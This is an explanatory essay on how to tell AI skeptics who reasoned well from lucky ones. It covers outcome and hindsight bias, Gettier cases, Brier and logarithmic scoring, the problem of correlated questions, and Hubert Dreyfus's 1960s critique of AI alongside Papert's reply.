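# How to tell AI skeptics who reasoned well from those who got lucky

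## Good reasoning, good outcomes and luck

People have made public forecasts about artificial intelligence since the field got its name in 1955, and enough time has passed to check many of them. Some came from skeptics, who predict that AI will achieve less than is widely claimed at the time, or achieve it later. Others came from boosters, who predict that AI will achieve more than most people expect, or achieve it sooner. It is often fairly easy to check whether a forecast came true, but harder to tell whether the forecaster had good reasons for it, because a forecast can come true despite bad reasoning or fail despite good reasoning. Psychologists, philosophers and decision analysts have studied the difference between reasoning well and being right, mostly without AI in mind.

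In 2015, two hypothetical skeptics, Nadia and Carl, each predict that no company will be running a robotaxi service at the start of 2020, meaning one that sells rides to the general public in cars with nobody at the wheel. Nadia has read engineers' reports on rare road situations, such as a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and has worked out that test cars meet new ones much faster than the engineers can deal with the old ones. Carl thinks it's obvious that machines cannot see, but he has no evidence for this. Both forecasts turn out to be right. Because the forecasts were the same, the outcome cannot show who reasoned better, but most people would rather have Nadia's opinion on the next question.

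Crossing the quality of the reasoning with the outcome gives four cases:

| | The forecast comes true | The forecast fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Sound reasoning** | Nadia predicts no robotaxis by 2020, from evidence about rare road situations. | A skeptic predicts that a chess program will lose to a champion who has won 19 of their last 20 games. The champion falls ill at the board and loses. |
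| **Unsound reasoning** | Carl predicts no robotaxis by 2020, because machines cannot see. | A booster watches a promotional film of a car driving itself down an empty road and predicts robotaxis in every large city by 2020. |

Decision analysts have long been familiar with the two mixed cases. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, illustrates both with an insurance office: a claim that looks routine on all the available evidence can still turn out to be expensive, and a claim that the office mishandles can still settle without trouble. The table is crude, though, because soundness comes in degrees and "comes true" covers several things that people tend to grade together.

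### Four things to grade

If forecasters are judged only on whether a robotaxi service ran, one who said "probably not" and one who said "not a chance" get the same mark.

Suppose Nadia had put the probability at 85 percent and Carl at 100. Carl was surely overconfident, but this one event can't show it. Scoring rules, which grade stated probabilities against outcomes, would even rank Carl slightly ahead, because he gave a higher probability to what happened. That kind of overconfidence would hurt his score only over many forecasts.

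Grading a forecaster's reasons means asking whether the premises had good support in 2015 and whether they made the conclusion about as likely as the forecaster said.

Finally, we can ask whether the forecast rested on those reasons. Perhaps Nadia made up her mind years earlier, out of a dislike of car companies, and collected the examples of the mattresses and police officers afterwards. Her argument would be just as good, and anyone else could use it, but it would tell us very little about how good her next forecast will be. One test is to ask whether she would have predicted the same thing if the engineers' reports had been encouraging. If so, the reports didn't influence her forecast. This is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, and even people's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable.

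### Three kinds of luck

The simplest kind of luck is a favorable chance event. A booster who backed the chess program against the champion had about one chance in twenty, judging by the record, and won because of an illness nobody could have foreseen. This kind of luck tends to even out over repeated forecasts, so a person who keeps treating one-in-twenty shots as favorites will soon have a poor record.

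A forecaster can also reach a true conclusion from a false premise, and repetition helps less in this case. Hetherington (2018) retells the standard illustration, Bertrand Russell's stopped clock from 1948, in *Knowing What Knowing Is*. You walk past a clock that reads 9:12 and conclude that it is 9:12. You are right, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. Although you have long relied on clocks, it seems wrong to say that you know the time.

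Philosophers had often analyzed knowledge as justified true belief, meaning that you know something if it is true, you believe it, and you have good grounds for believing it. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, attacked that analysis with two cases. In the first, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. In the second, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks Barcelona at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones is in fact driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

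These cases are awkward for anyone grading forecasts because Smith reasons well, with good evidence and valid deductions. Carl never had good grounds for his premise, but a third invented skeptic, Ines, is in Smith's position. She reads in a careful and usually reliable legal survey that every American state will forbid driverless cars until 2022, and concludes that there will be no robotaxi service by 2020. The survey is wrong, but her forecast comes true because the cars are not ready. Ines belongs beside Nadia in the top left cell of the table, even though she was lucky. She deserves full credit for her reasoning, but her next forecast deserves less trust than Nadia's as long as she still believes the survey.

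A University of Edinburgh teaching handout (2024) describes one reply to Gettier, which adds the condition that knowledge must not rest on any false presupposition. Someone who reads the time from the stopped clock presupposes that it is running, so their belief fails this condition. Checking a forecaster's premises one at a time is a good habit, but the condition seems too harsh as a strict rule. If Nadia relied on thirty reports and one was wrong, the other twenty-nine still support her forecast. It is better to ask whether the conclusion would still follow without the false premise. Hetherington allows that it may be impossible to explain fully what the stopped-clock belief lacks, but a grader can assess forecasts without a full explanation.

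The last kind of luck comes from numbers. Give 5,000 people ten yes-or-no questions and have each of them flip a coin for every answer. About five of them should get all ten right, and the chance that nobody does is under 1 percent. Each of the five was very lucky, but it was no surprise that there were some, and theirs are the names that people remember. Interviewing them about their methods is no help. What matters is how many people were guessing, and the ones who guessed wrong seldom advertise it. (Someone who predicts a crash every year until one arrives pulls off the same thing alone, with years in place of people.)

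### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is judging a decision or forecast as better or worse because of how things turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested for it by giving judges everything the decision maker had known, so that the outcome added no useful information. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the thinking behind the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

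Across all the matched pairs of cases, the version with the good outcome scored 0.70 higher. Each student saw both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the design probably understates the effect.

In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey used gambles for money and told the subjects to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled each one. This addressed the possibility that the students had thought physicians know things that a short description leaves out. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision to gamble scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result also affected the ratings when he turned it down. Taking the $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid out.

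In the most striking of the five experiments, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a fellow student choosing between two decks on behalf of both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck is half red, and the other is a mystery deck of unknown mix. In one condition, the fellow student draws first from the mystery deck and then switches to the ordinary one. If the first card was red, switching is a mistake, because a red card is some evidence that the mystery deck is mostly red. If it was black, switching is correct. A student who loses both draws has therefore decided better than one who wins both. Yet after two wins, 13 subjects became more willing to let the student choose for them again and 1 became less willing, while after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. Trusting an AI skeptic on the next question because their last prediction came true is much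 the same mistake.

Baron and Hershey questioned the last eight students in the medical experiment. Seven said outcomes should not count, and one was unsure. Four said they had not let outcomes affect their judgments, but all four had. If people can be this wrong about what influenced a judgment they made minutes ago, a forecaster's sincere account of the reasons behind a forecast is weak evidence too.

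Twenty students is a tiny sample, but the result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online and showed each person only one ending. The decision to operate scored 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. Unlike in 1988, most participants said that the outcome *should* count. Only 44 people said that it probably or definitely should not. They showed the bias too, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because there were so few of them. So the idea that people judge decisions by outcomes despite believing they shouldn't fits the Pennsylvania students, but not most of the online participants.

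### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias affects an earlier step, the estimate of the odds. It is the belief, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. Baron and Hershey fixed the odds in their cases to prevent this. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence reporting one of the endings as true, a different ending for each group, so three of the four were misinformed. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the passage.

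Among the English-speaking students, those who had read no ending gave the British a 33.8 percent chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57.2 percent. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3 to 38.4 percent among students who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, people rated an ending as more likely if they had read that it happened. The average increase was 10.8 points. It was still 9.2 points when he told people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and 8.7 when he asked them to guess what other students, who did not know the ending, had said.

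Another part of Fischhoff's study matters more for judging old forecasts. The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, from 1 to 7. The fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses averaged 5.78 among students who believed the British had won, and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. Knowing the outcome changes which reasons look good. A reader who knows that robotaxis came late will find Nadia's point about the mattress important. If they had come early, the same reader might have wondered why she paid so little attention to the falling price of sensors.

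Fischhoff also describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. A grader therefore needs the text the forecaster wrote at the time, and should put little weight on anyone's recollection of it, including the forecaster's.

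Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One failure, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found an effect of only 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. The other failure is nearly identical in content and wording, so the two may well report the same data. The effect in Fischhoff's design could be much smaller than it appeared in 1975. Of the two biases, outcome bias currently has firmer support.

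### When an outcome is evidence about reasoning

Being right is some evidence of having reasoned well, though often very weak evidence. Good reasoning should make people right more often, since otherwise they would have little reason to want it. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) reports that some management experts call outcomes "irrelevant as a measure of decision quality", but that goes too far.

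Baron and Hershey themselves accept using outcomes as evidence about a decision in two cases. The first is when the judge has no better way to find out what the decision maker knew. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle has crashed, for example, may reasonably suspect a bad decision. The second is when decision makers have a motive to hide what they knew, which makes outcomes even more useful. By the same logic, an outcome should count for more in judging a pundit who published only a prediction than in judging one who published ten pages of argument.

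The other use is learning the odds for similar cases. Drawing cards from a deck teaches you about its mix of colors, unless you already know that half the cards are red. Fischhoff makes the same point with a judge who has seen four wars just like the Gurkha one, two of which the Gurkhas won. After a third Gurkha victory, the judge may properly raise the estimate of their chances above 50 percent. The judge goes wrong only by supposing that people should have known the higher figure beforehand.

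Psychologists have argued over how often judging by outcomes is a mistake. Hershey and Baron objected in 1992 that research on judging by outcomes had not established that it was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their objection rested on a fallacy, and that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first deciding whether they are wrong to do so.

A track record can be much stronger evidence of sound reasoning than a single correct forecast. Suppose that sound reasoners get 70 percent of hard yes-or-no questions right, unsound ones get 50 percent, and you start out undecided about which kind someone is. One correct forecast raises your confidence that the person reasons soundly from 50 percent to 58 percent. Fourteen correct out of twenty raises it to about 84 percent. This works only if the twenty are all the forecasts the person made and are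 fairly independent. If all twenty rest on the belief that the technology is overhyped, they are worth closer to one forecast than to twenty as evidence.

A long and honest record cannot separate two people who would have made the same predictions for different reasons. Telling them apart requires a case where their reasons lead to different predictions. Carl's belief that machines cannot see rules out robotaxis in 2021 or 2030 as firmly as in 2020. Nadia's evidence was about how fast engineers were solving a list of problems, so it allowed that they might finish, at least in a city with wide roads and good weather. In October 2020, nine months after the date in the forecast, Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

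## What accuracy scores can show

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative for everyone else, so higher scores are better.

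No robotaxi service was running at the start of 2020, so Nadia's 15 percent chance of one scores 0.0225 and Carl's zero scores a perfect 0. Suppose they had also forecast the start of 2021, with Nadia saying 25 percent and Carl again saying zero. By then Waymo was selling rides in Phoenix, so Nadia scores 0.5625 on that question and Carl scores 1. Nadia's average is therefore better, at 0.29 to Carl's 0.50. Carl does much worse under the logarithmic score, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no number of later successes can make up for it. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong result and can no longer play.

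### Why both rules reward honesty

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier wanted to stop weather forecasters from "playing the system", which meant predicting whatever would score well instead of what they expected. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces to Good in 1952.

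Take an event whose true chance is r, and a forecaster who says q. With probability r the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − q)². Otherwise it is q². The expected score is therefore

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = r(1 − r) + (q − r)²

The forecast q does not affect r(1 − r), which Aldous calls "irreducible randomness" in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019). The other term is zero when q equals r and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when the forecaster says r.

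The expected logarithmic score is r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is (r − q) / (q(1 − q)), which is positive when q is below r and negative when q is above r, so the expected score is highest when q equals r.

Other rules that look just as fair fail this test. Suppose graders used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. On an event with a 30 percent chance, an honest forecaster would lose 0.42 on average and one who said zero would lose only 0.30, so the rule rewards people for sounding more certain than they are. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, showed how serious this problem can be, using 16,015 records of forecast air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts were overconfident, with errors larger than their stated spread implied. Four proper scores were best when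 the spread was widened by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.4. Two improper scores were best when the spread shrank to a twentieth of its size or less, which left almost no uncertainty in the forecasts.

Counting right answers is no better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that plain accuracy does not reward honest probabilities. A correct forecast made at 51 percent gets the same mark as one made at 99 percent.

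Even a proper scoring rule stops encouraging honest forecasts if only the winner is rewarded. MacKay notes that forecasters in second or third place near the end of a contest do better to gamble than to keep giving honest probabilities. Pundits are in much the same position, since people remember whoever made the boldest correct call and hardly anyone is famous for being well calibrated.

### Calibration and baselines

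Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of fifty events a 70 percent chance, about thirty-five should happen. Brier checked 85 forecasts of rain this way. When the forecasters put the chance at 80 percent or more, it rained half the time, and when they put it below 20 percent, it rained 7 percent of the time. They could tell wet weather from dry, but they were far too confident when they predicted rain.

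A forecaster can also be well calibrated and know nothing. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1 percent chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Someone else gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5 percent to each of the others. The second set of forecasts is clearly more useful, though it is worse calibrated because one front-runner in five won instead of one in ten. It also has a better (lower) Brier score, averaging 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the uniform forecasts.

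Both of those averages look very good next to 0.25, but one of them required no knowledge of the cardinals. A score therefore means little without a baseline, which is a simple forecast that a forecaster must beat to show skill. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts that average 0.095 on the modern scale, where scores are half what they were on his original scale. It rained three times out of ten, so a baseline of 30 percent every time would have scored 0.21. The forecasts removed a little over half of that error.

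Suppose a skeptic looks at 100 startling AI announcements, each promising something within a year, and gives each a 5 percent chance. Five come true, so the skeptic's Brier score is 0.0475. A booster forecasts 100 questions that are close to toss-ups and scores 0.20. The skeptic's score is four times better, but it only required knowing how often such announcements come true, while the booster did better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 percent every time. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of questions, and skeptics and boosters usually choose their own.

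The choice of baseline can determine whether an AI forecaster looks skilled. A booster who knows only that test results have been rising will beat a "no change" baseline in most years. A baseline that extends the recent trend is much harder for both skeptics and boosters to beat.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose the true chance is 30 percent on every question, and Ruth always forecasts 30 percent while Owen always forecasts 50. Owen scores 0.25 on every question. Ruth scores 0.49 when the event happens and 0.09 when it doesn't, so her average is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Her average advantage is 0.04 per question, which matches the (0.5 − 0.3)² given by the formula for the expected score.

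On any single question, though, Ruth is either 0.16 ahead or 0.24 behind. The standard deviation of the gap, a measure of its spread, is 0.40 × √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.183, more than four times her average advantage of 0.04. Averaging over n independent questions divides this spread by √n, which gives the standard error. A common rough test for ruling out chance is that the average gap should be at least two standard errors. For a gap of 0.04, √n must be at least 2 × 0.183 / 0.04, or about 9.2, so the test requires about 84 questions.

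After ten questions, Ruth has a 65 percent chance of being ahead, a 20 percent chance of a tie and a 15 percent chance of being behind. Even 84 questions are often inconclusive, because the measured gap varies around 0.04 from one set to the next and will be less than two standard errors in about half of them.

Ruth's and Owen's forecasts are also unusually far apart. If Owen said 40 percent, they would need 336 questions, because halving the gap between two forecasts quadruples the number of questions needed. MacKay calculates that someone who is 10 points off on events with a true chance of 50 percent has a 16 percent chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2 percent chance over 400.

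When many forecasters compete, the winner may be far from the most accurate. Aldous simulated a tournament of 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate, and the most accurate contestant never won. The best contestants gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same scores, while a few of the many slightly worse contestants had errors that happened to shift their answers toward the actual outcomes. When Aldous made even the best contestants less accurate, they won more often, though still less than one might expect. Aldous considers the model's assumption that contestants make their errors independently unrealistic. Still, MacKay won a 2010 World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002, about a tenth of a convincing margin, and says the win was probably luck.

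### Why AI questions count for so few

All of this assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ. The variance of an average, which is the square of its standard error, is then 1 + ρ(n − 1) times as large as it would be with independent questions. So n questions are worth only

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten questions are worth 2.7, 84 are worth 3.2, and no number of questions is ever worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated answers from a language model and calls the limit the "correlation ceiling". Ruth and Owen need 84 independent questions, so at this correlation no list, however long, will separate them. The correlation would have to be below about 0.012 for them to have any hope.

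Answers to questions about AI are correlated because most of them depend on how fast the whole field is moving. If companies find a better way to train models, the models are likely to improve at algebra, programming and translation within the same year. Epoch AI, a research group, compared results on 17 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Even between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, it was 0.68. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 model configurations that all had scores on the same 12 benchmarks. A single component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance in scores, and about half of the variation in the leading factor was associated with the models' release dates.

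Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. One underlying ability may raise them all, or companies may work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. The difference hardly matters for grading forecasts, since a general speedup or slowdown would move the outcomes together in both cases.

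These are correlations between models' scores, however, and they probably overstate the correlation between forecast outcomes, because forecasters already expect later models to be better. Forecast outcomes are correlated through the part of the pace of progress that nobody foresaw. The figure of 0.3 is therefore an illustrative assumption rather than a measurement. Questions about lawsuits or regulation probably depend less on the pace than questions about test results do.

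The ceiling also depends on how two forecasters disagree. It applies in full when one forecaster is higher by the same amount on every question, because a year of fast progress then helps that forecaster everywhere. Disagreements between a booster and a skeptic are often close to this. If each is higher on about half the questions, a surprise in the overall pace helps each of them on some questions and hurts them on others, so its effects mostly cancel out. A skeptic who expects faster progress than the booster in coding, but slower progress in robotics, is much easier to grade than one who expects slower progress in everything.

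Correlated questions also reward bold bets. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of questions about American politics in 2025, which forecasters answer before the 2024 election. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain has roughly an even chance of doing extremely well, and a much better chance of coming top than an honest forecaster who allows for both results. Answers to a list of AI questions similarly depend on the pace of progress, so the top places go to the boosters or skeptics who never considered any pace but the one that occurred. The statistical tests in *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of AI systems' forecasting ability, treat questions as independent, which is easier to defend for its questions from many fields than for a list about AI alone.

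### Likelihood ratios

With only a few questions' worth of evidence, a grader can still ask how far it favors one forecaster over another. The likelihood ratio is the probability that one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing, so the difference between two logarithmic scores is the logarithm of this ratio:

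ln p₁ − ln p₂ = ln(p₁ / p₂)

Over several questions, the scores add and the ratios multiply. Gneiting and Raftery note that Good called the logarithm of the ratio the "weight of evidence".

The ratio multiplies the odds that one forecaster's probabilities are right rather than the other's. A grader who starts at 50 percent should move to 67 percent after a ratio of 2 and to 91 percent after a ratio of 10. A grader who starts at 20 percent should move to 33 and 71 percent. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 3 is barely worth mentioning, and a ratio of 10 is real but not strong evidence. Carl's lead over Nadia on the 2020 question is a ratio of 1/0.85, or about 1.18, which should move a grader from 50 percent to 54 percent.

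If three events happen in ten questions, the ratio in Ruth's favor is 0.6³ × 1.4⁷, or about 2.3. At that rate it reaches 10 after about 28 questions. That is far fewer than 84 because a ratio of 10 is a less strict standard. If Owen's 50 percent were correct, luck could still produce a ratio that high in up to one case in ten.

Correlated outcomes can also exaggerate the evidence that one forecaster is better than another. Suppose a skeptic gave twice as much probability as a booster to what happened on each of ten questions. Multiplying the ten ratios gives 1,024, which looks like overwhelming evidence for the skeptic. If all ten outcomes came from a single slowdown, the correct figure is close to 2. Multiplying is safer when forecasters answer one question at a time and know the earlier results, because they have had the chance to learn from them, but public predictions about AI are usually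 made in a batch.

### Forecasts without numbers

Many AI skeptics have given no probabilities, writing only that machines "will never" do something or are "nowhere near" doing it. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, found a way to score this kind of writing. They listed 237 events predicted in 14 political forecasts by government and private intelligence analysts. Readers then gave each event the probability that the text seemed to imply, leaving aside their own opinions. Other people, who had not seen the documents, judged whether the events had happened.

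The readers agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70, and when two judges both reached a verdict, they agreed 79 percent of the time. But both groups disagreed about some sentences. Three readers gave probabilities of 70, 30 and 50 percent that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, and one judge then decided that it had happened while another decided that it hadn't. Lehner and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people took the single word "likely" to mean anything from 30 to 80 percent.

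So a grader should give vague words a range of probabilities and score both ends. The ranges in this table are only illustrations:

| Wording | Probability of the event | Brier score if it doesn't happen | Brier score if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Will never" | 1 to 5 percent | 0.0001 to 0.0025 | 0.98 to 0.90 |
| "Nowhere near" | 2 to 20 percent | 0.0004 to 0.04 | 0.96 to 0.64 |
| "Unlikely any time soon" | 10 to 40 percent | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.81 to 0.36 |

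Suppose a skeptic writes that machines are "nowhere near" passing some exam, and a booster gives them a 60 percent chance of passing within five years. If no machine passes, the booster scores 0.36, where lower is better, and the skeptic beats that at both ends of the range of probabilities that "nowhere near" could mean. If one does pass, the booster scores 0.16 and beats the skeptic at both ends. The skeptic's vagueness therefore doesn't affect which of them scores better, but it does matter in a comparison with a second skeptic who said 10 percent. If no machine passes, the second skeptic scores 0.01, and which skeptic did better depends on which end of the range the grader uses, so the grader should decline to rank them.

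No date can prove a prediction of "never" right, but a grader can score what it implies for particular dates. Someone who thinks a thing will never happen must also think it won't happen by 2030. The range of probabilities assigned to the event should stop short of zero, because the writer may have used "never" loosely, and a single miss at zero would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

To keep hindsight bias out, the grader should also set the range before looking at the outcome, or ask readers who don't know the outcome. The readers that Lehner and colleagues used showed no sign of the bias. Their readings separated events that happened from those that didn't by 15 points when made after the fact, compared with 37 points when made beforehand. But this is a weak test, because the two sets of readings covered different documents from different years.

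### The reasons behind a score

None of these calculations takes into account the reasons for a probability. The runner-up in MacKay's World Cup contest, the head of the mathematics department, simply submitted the probabilities implied by bookmakers' odds. The score was excellent, but nobody could tell from it whether the department head knew anything about football. Paleka and colleagues have the same worry about language models, which may repeat forecasts they find on a prediction market.

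## Hubert Dreyfus against the founders of AI

In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a long attack on AI researchers' claims about their ten-year-old field. He thought their methods were close to their limit, and for about twenty-five years he looked mostly right. By 2026 digital computers could do most of what he had said they could not. Both sides wrote out their reasons at length, so a grader can check which parts of each argument held up.

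### What the founders promised

The field got its name from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) quotes the proposal's opening paragraph. Ten men would work for two months on the conjecture that learning and every other part of intelligence could be described exactly enough for a machine to imitate it. They would look for ways to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The organizers expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems if the right group worked on it for a summer.

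That is hard to grade, because they did not say what would count as significant. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were much more definite. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the four predictions from a talk of 1957, which they published in 1958. Within ten years:

- a digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
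- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

Simon and Newell had some reason to be confident. Their program, the Logic Theorist, had just proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook using heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search. But when the deadline passed in November 1967, no computer was close to winning the chess title, and the other three predictions had not come true on any ordinary reading either. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Computers have since proved important new theorems, but most psychologists still don't write their theories as programs.

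### Dreyfus's argument

Dreyfus came to AI through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the research organization RAND. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its AI program, which Newell and Simon headed.

Dreyfus began by arguing that researchers in one area after another had an early success with easy cases, made large promises and then got stuck. He compared them to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress toward the moon. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played weak but legal chess on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, as far as he could see, programs had moved to a full-sized board but still played badly. The program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old beginner. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical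 dictionary, now thought the outlook "grim" for anyone still hoping for high-quality automatic translation.

A decade of poor results didn't show that the obstacles would last, so Dreyfus also tried to explain why they would. He took his main example about language from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading researcher on machine translation. A boy called John is looking for his toy box and finds it. The story ends, "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel held that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out. He thought it would need an encyclopedia of everything people know, and that the number of such facts was, in a sense, infinite. Dreyfus added that even a finite list would be too long to search, and that people don't use words according to strict rules. For example, "Stand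 near me" means a different distance when said to a child in a crowd than when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos.

Dreyfus thought context posed a further problem for computers. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and their meanings depend on it. He thought that a computer must settle what each item means before using it, so it would have to settle every word before it could settle any. A programmer also could not list in advance which facts matter. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, jockey and past results, but occasionally the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner decides the race. A machine could never finish checking every such possibility, and if it skipped some, it would sometimes miss the deciding fact.

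Dreyfus based his point about unconscious recognition on a chess player whom Newell and Simon had recorded thinking aloud. The player notices that a rook is undefended and then works through the possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions per move, which seems too few for checking every piece and its defenders. Simon's explanation was that the player noticed the rook through a fast unconscious search. Dreyfus asked why, if the unconscious search is so good, the player drops it halfway and carries on slowly and consciously. He concluded that people take in cues from the whole board without examining any of them separately, and that these cues make one part of the board look interesting.

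Dreyfus concluded that a digital computer, which works in separate steps on separate symbols, could handle only what someone had made fully explicit. That covered simple logic and checkers, but chess and go only to a small extent, and everyday language and the recognition of varied or distorted patterns not at all. Significant progress on these would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and the only known example was the brain. He granted that a digital computer could in principle imitate a brain by solving the equations that describe its physics, but nobody knew the equations, and he expected that solving them would take far too long.

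Bar-Hillel had suggested solving this problem by building machines that learn. Dreyfus rejected the idea, using an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. If you point at a table and say "brown" to a child who knows no language, the child can't tell whether you mean the color, the shape or the table itself. Children work out what is meant because they share activities and interests with the people who teach them. So Dreyfus argued that learning a language already requires the abilities that computers lack.

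Seven years later, in *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) went further and wrote that there were reasons "in principle" why AI could never be completely realized. He thought that a machine which only passes from one definite state to another could not simulate how people discover what they need as they go along.

### Papert's reply and a game of chess

The fullest reply came from Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) separates three claims that Dreyfus tended to treat as one: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that progress has stalled, and that the limit lies just beyond what programs can already do. Knowing that a limit exists doesn't help guide research unless someone can say where it is. And a stall doesn't show that the limit is near, because the programs might be full of bugs or the computers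 too small.

Papert's best point was about computer size. He wrote that even if the machines had caused every failure, one could still ask whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Dreyfus never asked this question. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had about 9 kilobytes of memory (73,728 bits). A 100-gigabyte language model, which is not large by the standards of 2026, is more than ten million times that size.

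Papert also caught Dreyfus in a serious arithmetic mistake. Dreyfus had said that checkers programs did well because they could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead, whereas chess programs had to guess which lines were worth following. With about seven legal moves at each turn, looking twenty moves ahead means exploring 7²⁰ sequences, or roughly 80 quadrillion. At a million sequences a second, choosing a single move would take about 2,500 years. Checkers programs must have been skipping lines too, so Dreyfus had mistaken a difference of degree between the games for a difference in kind.

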